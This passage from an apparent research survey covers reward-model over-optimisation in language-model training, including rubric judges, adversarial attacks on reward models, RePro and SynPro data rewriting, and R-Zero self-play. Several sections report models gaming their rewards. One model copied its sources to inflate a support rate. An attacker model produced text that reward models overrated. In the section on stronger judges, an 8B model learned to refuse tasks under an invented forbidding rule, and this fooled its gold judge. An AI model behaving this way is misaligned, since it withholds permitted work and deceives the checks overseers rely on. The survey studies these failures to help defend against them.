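Later work found similar patterns under other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn directly from preference pairs and have no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested it on a separate benchmark with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%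 around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The decline was 21.5 points on science questions. The training judge often credited criteria that the stronger judge rejected, but the reverse happened at most 3.1% of the time.

### Adversarial text

Classifiers have a similar problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong, such as a photograph with changes too small for people to notice. Gao and colleagues note that researchers have found such examples in all kinds of neural networks since at least 2013. According to *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), earlier studies found the same weakness in language model judges, where adding a short phrase, or even one punctuation mark, can produce a high score regardless of the answer's quality.

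In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker model to find such errors in three leading reward models. The attacker's reward rose when the target reward model scored its response highly and fell when a second reward model did, so it learned to write text that only the target overrated. Human annotators compared the attacker's responses with ordinary ones and confirmed that the three targets had preferred the worse response in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. Some of the attacker's responses had no punctuation, and others had nonsense in the middle. Swapping words for synonyms, which is closer to the small changes used in classic adversarial attacks, succeeded in only 13% to 20% of cases.

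A teacher's training resembles another of their comparisons, in which they trained a model on the target's score alone for three times as long as was useful, and the model fooled the target in 18% to 24% of cases. In a separate test with a simulated gold model, the over-optimised responses were often still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. So a teacher trained under an ordinary judge will probably find fewer and milder errors than a dedicated attacker would, at least in runs of this length.

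The attacks can also be used to repair the judge. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of them to the reward model's training data, marked as the worse response in each pair, and retrained it. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models trained against the repaired judge kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, and in the simulated test it did little to raise the best score that training reached. The improvement was barely visible on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, where the judge's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that language models drifted less from their starting point when the reward model had been through adversarial training. It reports that a language model judge preferred those models'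 responses, but this is weaker evidence because that judge may have errors of its own.

### Ensembles and rubrics

Another defence is to average the scores of several judges. If one judge in four gives a 10 to exercises with the stock phrase and the other three correctly give them a 2, the average is 4, and an ordinary exercise scores higher. Averaging doesn't help if all four judges make the same mistake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early study of this defence, and Bukharin and colleagues summarise later work as finding that ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it.

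*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tried an ensemble of four evaluators from different developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on one reward model mostly failed on the others, but their attacker lost reward when a second model gave its text a high score. That penalty discouraged the attacker from exploiting shared errors, whereas training against an average rewards a model for exploiting them.

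A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step, even though rubrics are meant to leave a judge less room for error. Yang and colleagues therefore left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% when they dropped half of the criteria, compared with 50.4% when they used the full rubric. Dropping half of the criteria barely changed the peak score, and the score still fell 16.4 points from that peak. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses produced worse results than leaving the rubric unchanged.

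*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that raised an agent's judged score from 23.1% to 80.0% by finding wording that the judge favoured. Rewording the judge's criteria may not help much. In the same paper, four rounds of refining the rubric for a judge of code quality brought its ratings no closer to those of experts.

### A checker that was right about the sentences

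Sometimes the reward goes wrong although the judge's individual verdicts are correct. This happened in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, where a model raised its share of supported sentences by copying from the sources. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, then

reward = support rate of own sentences + ρ × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of own sentences)

In one set of human-labeled answers, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves lacked support, compared with 1.9% of the sentences they copied. At those rates, a model that switched from writing every sentence itself to copying every sentence would raise its reward from 87.8% to 98.1% without getting better at writing supported sentences.

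During training, Qwen3.5-9B's reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, while the share of its text that was copied rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and its score for including the expected facts fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled, to 14.7%. With a penalty on copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of questions.

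The fix was to give credit only to sentences that were the model's own, added information beyond the question, and had support in the passages. Training also compared individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence no longer earned credit from good sentences around it. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median effect was a 38% lower error rate in the model's own sentences and 46% more supported ones. Judges of whole answers still rated the new model's answers about the same as the original's. A more accurate checker would not have fixed the original reward, because the passages did support the copied sentences. A teacher model rewarded for rewriting web pages faithfully could also copy its source, and its student would then receive the same text again.

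### Stronger judges and fresh labels

Many developers would respond to these errors by getting a better judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that helps, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and training smaller judges to match its scores. Every judge that scored without reasoning first, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to severe reward hacking. With larger judges, the hacking began later and the gold judge's scores peaked higher. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented the hacking.

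They then trained small judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning before giving a score. The gold judge's scores now rose along with the training judge's, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that a small model, with eight billion parameters, had learned to refuse the task, invent a rule that forbade it, and add a note approving of the refusal. It did this consistently across the 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge still gave these outputs high scores after several attempts to use its instructions to warn it about the pattern. The same model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. This is the manipulation that Gao and colleagues had warned about.

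A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed examples did little to predict these results. Two of the reasoning judges had nearly identical agreement scores, 85.9 and 86.0. Training against the first produced the outputs that fooled the gold judge, but training against the second, which had learned from the gold judge's scores but not its reasoning, led to ordinary reward hacking that the gold judge could detect.

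Even a judge that applies its rubric correctly can only mark what the rubric covers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training, while there was no such trend under a strong judge. Yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes that better judging reduces exploitation but cannot make up for failures that the rubric doesn't mention.

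The developer can also improve the result by collecting new labels on what the model writes now and retraining the judge before continuing. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run of length d into k such rounds should add b × d × log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The coefficient a stays the same in this formula, so the shortfall from random error remains.

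In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of iterated RLHF on small models, with a larger reward model providing the labels instead of people. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round. For most methods the gains tailed off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new judge on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. Restarting the language model from its original weights each round was safer, because a model that continued from over-optimised weights often failed to recover. But new labels cannot correct an error the labeller shares, and the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment would have rated the invented refusals favourably.

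### A few known answers

Developers can also limit how long a model trains against a judge. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, puts the reward that is easiest to game in the last stage. Stopping before accuracy fell would also have avoided the collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, but developers need known answers to tell when to stop.

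Known answers were more useful in that study when they were put in the evaluator's prompt for a fraction of the problems. With answers for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable through the long training run, and with 1% it slipped only slightly. The study suggests that the known answers keep the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting.

The reward's logarithmic scale probably helped as well. Suppose a persuasive wrong solution raises the evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%. The reward rises by about 0.1. If an evaluator that has the right answer gives the same solution a probability of 0.1%, the loss is about 6.9. When the evaluator has the answer for one problem in ten, the expected loss is about seven times the gain. At one in a hundred, it is slightly smaller than the gain, which would fit the slight decline. The method doesn't divide rewards by their standard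 deviation, so large losses aren't scaled down in the update. The problems also don't indicate to the model whether the evaluator will have the answer.

An answer key can show whether a teacher's exercise has the right answer, but not whether the exercise would help the student. The nearest equivalent for checking that is a grounded reward, which takes far more resources than looking up an answer. If it were also enough to use grounded rewards on 1% of the data, many developers could do so, but the 1% result comes from one small model on one set of school problems.

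## Rewriting web text for pretraining under a learned quality score

Measuring how much a judge's errors harm a student requires training a student on text the judge approved. Two systems do this for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. In both, the teacher rewrites web pages, a learned quality score supplies part of its reward, and the student is a new model trained partly on the rewrites.

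Developers usually discard most of the pages they collect because poor pages make a model worse, but the good pages are no longer enough for the largest models. *RePro* trains a small teacher to make more of the collected pages usable.

### RePro's reward

The starting data was 72 billion tokens of web text that had undergone only rule-based filtering and deduplication. The teacher was either OLMo2-1B-Instruct or Qwen3-4B, open models with one and four billion parameters. It rewrote each training page eight times, and GRPO compared the eight versions with one another.

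The judge is DataMan, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It grades a text from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria, such as coherence and topic focus, and adds an overall grade, which is the one that counts here. Three faithfulness rewards compare the rewrite with its source:

reward = 3 × (grade of rewrite − grade of source) + meaning + structure + length

Each of the last three terms is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The meaning check requires a BERTScore of at least 0.65. BERTScore matches words between two texts by how similarly a language model represents them, and identical texts score 1. For the structure check, Qwen3-4B is given a few examples and judges whether the rewrite keeps the source's format, such as a list. A rewrite fails the length check if it is more than 1.25 times as long as the source.

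Subtracting the source's grade doesn't affect training. All eight rewrites in a group have the same source, so its grade cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

Suppose DataMan gives a page a 3. Some possible rewrites would earn:

| Rewrite | Quality part | Faithfulness part | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Careful rewrite with a grade of 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Invented expansion with a grade of 5 that fails every check | 6 | 0 | 6 |
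| Careful rewrite with a grade of 5 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

If only the quality part counts, the last two rows earn the same reward, and the teacher will come to favour whichever is easier to write. Under the full reward, the expansion still earns as much as the careful rewrite with a 4, but the careful rewrite with a 5 earns more than either, so the method depends on the teacher being able to write such pages. Apparently it could, since the share of pages with a 5 rose from 20% in the source text to 60% after rewriting, compared with 25% with an untrained teacher.

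DataMan also grades the rewrite without access to the source. If the reward included only the quality part, the same text would score highest for every page, and a teacher that optimised perfectly could ignore its input. The faithfulness checks make the best rewrite depend on the page, so some of the web's variety carries over into the output.

The researchers expected a teacher trained on faithfulness alone to copy its source, as the model in *Copying Is Not Grounding* did, so they did not train one. An exact copy passes all three checks but gains nothing from the quality term, so the full reward encourages the teacher to change the page.

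### The same judge with and without constraints

To test the effect of the faithfulness constraints, the researchers trained another Qwen3-4B teacher with all three faithfulness weights set to zero. DataMan's grade rose quickly and levelled off near its maximum, but the measures of meaning, structure and length all got worse, which the reward alone would not have shown.

Each teacher then rewrote pages from the pool. Half of the training data for a student was the 7.2 billion highest-scoring tokens of rewritten text, and the other half was the 7.2 billion highest-scoring tokens of original text. The scores came from fastText, a classifier that scores a page by its words and short phrases. A student with 400 million parameters trained on this mixture for 28.8 billion tokens, or two passes. Its Core score is its average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers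 give 1.

| Source of the rewritten half | Student's Core score |
|---|---|
| None (14.4 billion tokens of original text) | 0.189 |
| Teacher trained on DataMan's grade alone | 0.195 |
| Untrained teacher with a prompt | 0.198 |
| Untrained teacher with a prompt that describes all four rewards | 0.199 |
| Teacher trained on the full reward | 0.217 |

Training the rewriter against the judge alone did no better than prompting it. Adding the constraints, with the same judge at the same weight, produced almost three times as much gain over the original text as prompting did. Describing the rewards in the prompt hardly helped, so the gain came from the training and not from better instructions.

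Whether 0.195 is meaningfully lower than 0.198 depends on how much the scores vary by chance. The researchers repeated a run on original text with three random seeds and got a standard deviation of only 0.00025. By that measure, the difference of 0.004 between the quality-only teacher and the untrained one is about 16 standard deviations. But they could not repeat the teacher's training or the rewriting, both of which probably add variation, so their noise estimate is more likely to be too low than conservative, as they call it.

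Two other comparisons suggest a larger margin of error. When the researchers changed only the untrained teacher's sampling settings, which control how varied its word choices are, the student's score ranged from 0.197 to 0.200. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) ran 72 student trainings with different seeds in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* The scores' standard deviations were between 0.0016 and 0.0049 on a scale of 0 to 1, though the benchmarks were different. Chance could therefore explain why the quality-only teacher did slightly worse than the untrained one, but it is unlikely to explain the 0.022 difference between the quality-only teacher and the fully rewarded one.

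Most of that difference came from a few kinds of task. On commonsense reasoning, the student scored 0.224 with the quality-only rewrites and 0.285 with the full-reward rewrites. On reading comprehension, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.068 and 0.072.

The full reward also helped larger students. With the smaller teacher, the Core score rose from 0.286 to 0.297 for a student of 1.4 billion parameters, and from 0.354 to 0.367 for one of 2.8 billion. The researchers tested the quality-only teacher only at 400 million parameters, so its effect on larger students is unknown. Results from WRAP, an earlier method, give some reason for pessimism. WRAP prompts a model to rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia and has no faithfulness reward. Its rewrites gave the smallest student a score of 0.195, slightly better than original text, but gave the 2.8-billion-parameter student 0.340, clearly worse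 than original text. The researchers suspect that narrowing the data or moving it away from the originals hurts larger students' performance more.

### What the quality-only teacher wrote

The researchers removed one constraint at a time to see what each prevented. Without the meaning reward, the average BERTScore was 0.56, compared with 0.75 under the full reward and 0.69 for the untrained teacher. Without the structure reward, the teacher wrote far too many pages in Markdown, a notation for headings, bold type and lists. Without the length reward, its texts became much longer.

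The quality-only teacher, which had none of the three constraints, showed some of these behaviours together. One web page listed five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War in about 50 words, surrounded by advertising and leftover code. The teacher turned it into an essay of nearly 300 words. It kept the death tolls but added the campaign's aims, the difficulty of the terrain and the themes of the annual commemorations. It also gave 19 May 1915 as the start of the operation, although the landings took place on 25 April, so a student trained on the essay would learn the wrong date.

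A judge without access to the source would give the essay a high grade because it is fluent, well organised and more informative than the original list. The fully rewarded teacher kept the five facts and dropped the advertising, but still added that the Allies had made "initial advances", which is not in the source.

The fastText filter selected the rewritten half of the data for every student in the table, including the one that scored 0.195, so filtering did not undo the damage. Like DataMan, fastText scores a page without comparing it with the source, so it cannot distinguish a clean rewrite from fluent text that is made up.

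### A good filter can be a poor reward

The researchers also tried fastText as the teacher's quality reward. The reward soon reached its ceiling because the teacher learned that an academic tone was enough to score well. Its version of the Gallipoli page describes the page instead of rewriting it. It opens with a statement that the text outlines five significant facts, and it describes the losses as substantial but omits all the page's casualty figures.

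Although fastText failed as a reward, it was much better than DataMan at choosing pages. When the researchers used each score to select original text for a student of 1.4 billion parameters, the student's Core score was 0.286 with fastText and 0.256 with DataMan. Random selection gave 0.250, so DataMan, which had worked as a reward, was barely better than chance as a filter.

This makes sense because a filter only ranks existing pages, and few people wrote those pages to score well on fastText, whereas training rewards the teacher for producing text that the score overrates.

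A third candidate was influence, which estimates how much a text would help the student. The reward stayed low throughout training and finally dropped to zero when the teacher stopped rephrasing. The researchers think the signal was too fine-grained for the teacher to learn from.

### SynPro adds an estimate of the student's gain

Yu and Xiong, who also developed RePro, later made influence work by combining it with other rewards. Their new system, SynPro, is for cases in which a developer has far too little text. In the main experiment, a student with 400 million parameters has 0.8 billion tokens of web text, a tenth of what would be optimal for its size. The usual remedy is to go over the same pages until the student stops improving. SynPro's teachers write new versions of the pages, either by rephrasing them or by turning them into questions and answers. Whenever the student stops improving,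 the teachers train again with the current student's influence estimates and write another set. The reward is

reward = quality + faithfulness + 3 × influence

SynPro uses DataMan's grade as its quality score, this time without the redundant subtraction. For a rephrased page, it multiplies RePro's three checks, so a page that fails any of them loses the whole faithfulness point. Questions and answers can't keep the source's format, so a small classifier instead checks whether they are on topic and correct according to the source.

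Yu and Xiong report results as a recovery ratio. It compares a student with one that only repeats the small collection and one that trains on plentiful fresh text:

recovery ratio = (student's accuracy − accuracy with repetition) / (accuracy with fresh text − accuracy with repetition)

Average accuracy over nine tasks was 46.75% with repetition and 51.21% with fresh text. SynPro's student reached 50.27%, recovering 79% of the difference. The table below also gives this percentage with one of the nine tasks, CommonsenseQA, excluded from the average.

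| Version of SynPro | Average accuracy | Recovery ratio | Ratio without CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rewards | 50.3% | 79% | 72% |
| No influence reward | 49.1% | 52% | 47% |
| No faithfulness reward | 48.5% | 39% | 47% |
| No reinforcement learning | 48.5% | 39% | 45% |
| No quality reward | 47.9% | 26% | 33% |

Without the faithfulness reward, training the teachers worked no better than prompting them. This repeats RePro's result in a harder test, because these teachers still had the influence reward, which estimates what would help the student. As in RePro, the rewrites also drifted from their sources, with an average BERTScore of 0.52, compared with 0.68 for the untrained teacher and 0.75 for SynPro.

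The last row is the best evidence in favour of the judge. Faithfulness and influence without DataMan recovered only 26%. Adding DataMan's grade raised recovery by 53 points, more than adding either faithfulness or influence to the other two. A developer who had seen only the quality-only run in RePro might have concluded that DataMan was useless as a reward and discarded the part of the system that contributed most.

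A plausible explanation is that many kinds of changes can raise DataMan's grade, but only some of them help a student. The teacher can correct the grammar and delete a menu bar, or it can pad the page with material of its own. The faithfulness checks discourage padding. Among rewrites that keep the source's content, those with higher grades probably tend to be more useful. When the RePro researchers had a model classify the changes in 100 of their rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common, followed by removing irrelevant material.

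The SynPro percentages look more precise than they are. Each percentage point of recovery is less than 0.05 points of accuracy, and Yu and Xiong report no repeated runs for these versions. The teachers trained without the quality reward did worse than untrained ones by only 0.6 points of accuracy, which could be chance. The gap between 39% and 79% recovery is 1.8 points of accuracy, which is less likely to be chance.

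Much of that gap comes from CommonsenseQA, on which accuracy was 38.8% with all three rewards and 32.0% without faithfulness. RePro left this task out of its own tests because the results were unstable. Excluding CommonsenseQA reduces the benefit of the faithfulness reward from 40 points of recovery to 25. The order of the versions stays much the same, and the full system is still well ahead.

### Checks with measures not used in training

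A student's test results are the main evidence that a teacher has learned something useful, but both papers also look for signs that the teacher merely learned to satisfy its judges. RePro uses fastText for this check. Because DataMan supplied the reward, the researchers argue that an improvement on fastText cannot come from over-fitting to DataMan. Of the rewritten text that fastText ranked highest, 63.5% came from pages it had originally placed below the cutoff, compared with 31.0% for an untrained teacher.

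The argument is weaker than it sounds because two quality scores can have the same weakness. The researchers' own experiment shows that an academic tone is enough to inflate fastText scores, and DataMan may well reward a similar tone. The check would also be more convincing if it had detected a bad run, but the comparison leaves out the quality-only teacher, which is known to have failed. If that teacher's essays had scored just as well on fastText, the check would have missed the failure.

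A test of content is more informative because it compares the rewrites with their sources. The researchers extracted the key points of 30,000 pages and found that RePro's rewrites preserved 95% of them and omitted far fewer than the prompted methods did.

SynPro's checks are broader. For rephrased pages, Yu and Xiong also measured similarity with a model other than the one BERTScore uses, and SynPro's output was again closest to the sources. When they replaced BERTScore in the reward with another similarity model, they recovered 77% instead of 79%, so the result does not depend on using BERTScore specifically.

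Training improved SynPro's questions and answers much less on an independent measure than on the one used as the reward. The classifier that supplied the reward rated 96.1% of SynPro's outputs as faithful, compared with 34.8% of the untrained teacher's. Yu and Xiong also checked how many of the names in each output appeared in its source. At least four-fifths did in 76% of SynPro's outputs and in 62% of the untrained teacher's. The two measures test different things, since an answer can use the right names and still be wrong. But if part of the improvement on the classifier were over-optimisation, one would expect a much smaller improvement on the independent measure.

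The student's results on other material are more reassuring. A student with 1.1 billion parameters predicted unseen text from three large collections, two of them unlike its training data, better after SynPro than after repetition. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 30.5% to 33.3%, and it kept most of its advantage on the original nine tasks after further training on instructions. In another test at the smaller scale, Yu and Xiong built the teacher from the repetition student itself, so the teacher could not add knowledge from an outside model. SynPro still recovered 68% with this teacher. The judges in the reward were outside models, but they only graded text.

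These tests compare the finished system with repetition. They show that SynPro's students learned more, but they don't isolate the effect of the faithfulness reward. The evidence for that reward still comes from the nine tasks and the smallest student.

The form of the data may also account for some of the gain. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better pretraining data with data that resembles the benchmarks. In one of their comparisons, rewriting pages as tables with a question attached raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by almost 19 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a passage. SynPro writes questions and answers and estimates influence from FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. Both choices bring the training data closer to the form of the tests. The best answer to this concern is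 the improved prediction of ordinary text, which is not in that form.

### Which kind of faithfulness matters

RePro's student experiment removed the rewards for meaning, structure and length together, so it doesn't show which of them the student needed. Other results suggest that keeping the source's format has little value in itself. Niklaus and colleagues compared prompts for rewriting the same web text. Students trained on pages rewritten as mathematics problems averaged 15.3 on their benchmarks, and those trained on tables averaged 14.8. Those trained on Wikipedia-style paraphrases averaged 13.1, below the 13.8 for the best original web text. SynPro's questions and answers abandon the source's format completely, yet leaving them out reduced recovery to 29%.

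Even accuracy can matter less than expected in pretraining data. When Niklaus and colleagues asked several small models to turn web pages into mathematics problems, Qwen 3 followed the instructions almost perfectly, and 79% of its equations were correct. Only 57% of SmolLM2's equations were correct, and 23% of its supposed mathematics problems contained no digits. Yet across four kinds of rewriting, models trained on SmolLM2's texts averaged 16.6 and those trained on Qwen 3's averaged 14.5, even though a judge of individual pages would surely have preferred Qwen 3's.

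Niklaus and colleagues blame "template collapse". Of 10,000 problems written by Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and there were only 40 different openings. SmolLM2 produced 1,897 openings. This explanation fits these two models better than the others. Falcon 3 had only 476 openings but came second, while Gemma 3 had almost as many as SmolLM2 but came second to last. SmolLM2 was also trained on rewriting, which may explain part of its lead.

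None of these models had trained against a judge, so the comparison shows only what such a judge could miss. RePro's structure reward may have helped because a teacher that has to keep each source's format cannot give thousands of different pages the same layout. If so, the student benefited from the varied formats, and another way of keeping the output varied might have worked equally well.

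## Question writers rewarded for the solver's disagreement

The RePro and SynPro teachers rewrote existing pages, so their rewards could compare the output with a source. A teacher that invents questions has no source, and often nobody has checked the answers. Several systems since 2025 instead judge each question by the student's attempts to answer it. The student answers several times, and the teacher's reward is highest when the answers are split. Researchers call this self-play because the teacher and student usually start as the same model.

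The idea has a sound basis. Under GRPO, a question changes nothing in the student if every answer to it earns the same reward.

### One iteration of R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one base model and no questions or answers from people. The teacher trains first, for five steps, while the student stays fixed. Its prompt asks for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The student answers each problem ten times, and s is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The teacher's reward is

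reward = 1 − 2 × |s − ½| − repetition penalty

with a floor of zero. For the penalty, the system groups problems in the same batch that have similar wording, and charges each problem its group's share of the batch. If half of the batch consists of near-copies, each of them loses 0.5.

The teacher then stays fixed and writes 8,000 problems. The student again answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Training treats this label as correct, and no step in the loop checks whether it is. A problem enters the student's dataset only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label. The student then trains on this dataset for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

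With Qwen3-4B-Base, the student's average score on a set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first iteration and reached 49.1 in the third. The project page for *R-Zero* gives 44.4 for a student trained on an untrained teacher's questions, so training the teacher accounts for about two-thirds of the first iteration's gain. The page also averages the mathematics score with three general reasoning tests, and that average peaked in the second iteration.

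### What an even split can mean

A smoother reward of the same kind is 4s(1 − s), where s is the fraction of the solver's answers that match the majority answer. This is four times the variance of a score that is 1 for each matching answer and 0 for the rest.

| The student's ten answers | 4s(1 − s) | R-Zero's reward before the penalty | In the student's dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 0 | 0 | No |
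| 8 agree | 0.64 | 0.4 | No |
| 7 agree | 0.84 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 5 agree | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 agree, the others all differ | 0.64 | 0.4 | No |

A student's answers can split because a problem is hard but within the student's reach, or because it has no definite answer, as when a question asks whether some unspecified number is even. If the student guesses yes or no at random, that question earns an average of 0.9 under 4s(1 − s), while a sound question that the student answers correctly eight times out of ten earns 0.64. R-Zero's formula widens the gap, giving the unanswerable question an average of 0.75 and the sound one 0.4.

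The dataset filter further favors the unanswerable question, which has an 89% chance of getting through. A sound question that the student answers correctly 80% of the time has only a 32% chance, because it usually produces eight or more matching answers out of ten, and the filter rejects it. Huang and colleagues expect the filter to remove ambiguous problems, since these often produce very low agreement. This works if a flawed problem produces many different answers. If there are only two possible answers, at least five out of ten always match, so agreement is never very low.

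The filter also has no effect on the teacher's reward. In the last row of the table, the system discards the problem but the teacher still earns 0.4, the same as for the sound question with eight matching answers.

Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with a result from earlier work. The KL divergence between the current student and the best possible one is at least s(1 − s)/(2β²), where β is a fixed setting. This bound is largest at an even split, so they argue that an even split leaves the most room for learning. But the "best" student is the one that earns the highest reward, and R-Zero rewards its student for matching the majority answer. The formula therefore measures how far the student can still move towards its own most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

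### Labels that get worse

To estimate how many labels were right, Huang and colleagues compared samples of them with answers from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Iteration | Student's mathematics average | Labels matching GPT-4o | Labels matching Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

The two columns differ by as much as 14 points, so the levels are uncertain, but both fall steeply.

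A student can learn from its own majority vote as long as the most common of its ten answers is right more often than a single answer. In the first iteration, the untrained student matched GPT-4o on 48% of the questions, and its majority vote matched on 79%. By the third iteration, the student that supplied the labels matched on 45%, and its majority vote on 63%. The gap had shrunk from 31 points to 18, so the student had less to gain from imitating its own majority.

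Harder questions probably explain part of the decline. The student from the first iteration matched GPT-4o on 59% of that iteration's questions but only 47% of those from the third. A rise in ambiguous questions would produce the same pattern, though, because two models are less likely to agree on questions with no single answer.

The mathematics average dropped in the fourth iteration, and smaller models peaked earlier. Huang and colleagues suspect a loss of diversity, or a feedback loop that amplifies the model's own biases. They doubt that wrong labels are the main cause. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first iteration, when 71% of its labels were right, while the four-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% of its labels were right.

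Judging by their scores, the models can tolerate more wrong labels than this suggests. The smallest model lost only 0.2 points in the second iteration. Each of the three models had one drop of more than two points, in an iteration when 42% to 52% of the labels were right. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model regained 1.2 points in the fourth iteration, when only 45% of the labels were right, so label accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

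Results were worse when one model filled both roles. Label accuracy fell to 33% by the third iteration, and the student's score peaked after the first iteration. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model becomes overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

### Checked answers are not enough

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model also acts as both teacher and solver, but the tasks are coding problems, and running the code determines the correct answer. As the teacher, the model earns the same solve-rate reward as the comparison teacher that Sundaram and colleagues built. Systems that write theorems, such as Self-Guided Self-Play, can similarly use a proof checker to verify solutions.

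Absolute Zero checks its answers, but it did not score higher than R-Zero on tests outside coding. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, compared the two methods on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 41.9 before training, 46.9 with Absolute Zero and 48.2 with R-Zero. R-Zero had the advantage of training on mathematics, and the Absolute Zero figure came from another group's report.

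*OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) applied Absolute Zero and R-Zero to a more capable student, Qwen3-8B, which had already been through extensive training in reasoning. Its mathematics average fell from 73.8 to 71.8 with Absolute Zero, even though a program checks the teacher's answers in that method, and to 71.1 with R-Zero.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists R-Zero and Language Self-Play (Kuba and colleagues) among the methods that plateau or collapse. It argues that errors build up because nothing outside the model corrects them, and that the teacher can't challenge the student much because it knows only what the student knows. A plateau doesn't always come early, however. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to models that handle both images and text, and its student was still improving in the fifth iteration, when its average accuracy reached 56.6%.

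### Repetition and diversity rewards

Without the repetition penalty, R-Zero's mathematics average would have been 45.8 instead of 49.1. The penalty compares only the wording of problems in the same batch, so a teacher can avoid it by rephrasing an old idea or returning to it in a later batch. Annotators for Kwan and colleagues labelled 50 R-Zero problems by topic and found them concentrated in a few categories.

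OpenSIR rewards diversity more directly. One model alternates between teacher and student, starting from the single problem "What is 1+1?". The system converts each new problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and rewards the problem for its distance from the most similar earlier one. A reworded version of an earlier problem therefore earns little. In the threshold case, repeating a single item was optimal because each item's reward was independent of the others, a condition that doesn't hold here.

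Kwan and colleagues removed this reward to test its effect on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The number of different mathematical concepts in the teacher's problems fell from 5,914 to 3,328. The count probably includes close variants as separate concepts, since a school curriculum contains far fewer than 5,914. The student's scores also fell, from 17.0 to 14.5 in general reasoning and from 29.6 to 26.8 in mathematics, where it had scored 25.6 before training, so the extra variety helped the student.

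The diversity reward delayed the plateau but did not prevent it. In a longer run, the mathematics score rose to 33.5 by step 300 and then stayed near 33 until the run ended at step 500. The problems had become narrower in topic and difficulty by step 300. This was a single run, so the exact timing means little.

A small diversity bonus may have almost no effect. *CS224R Final Report*, a Stanford course project, trained a teacher to set Countdown puzzles, in which the student combines given numbers to reach a target. A simple program checked the answers, so the labels were reliable. The teacher still settled on a single hard difficulty, and its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell to zero. The student averaged 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for one trained without the teacher.

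### Ill-posed questions and validity gates

One of OpenSIR's early problems asked for the lowest regular ticket price at which a group would pay no more for VIP tickets, but it did not give the VIP price. Only a quarter of the student's answers agreed. If the reward were 4s(1 − s), where s is the share of answers that agree, this problem would receive 0.75, while a sound question that the student answers correctly 80% of the time would receive 0.64.

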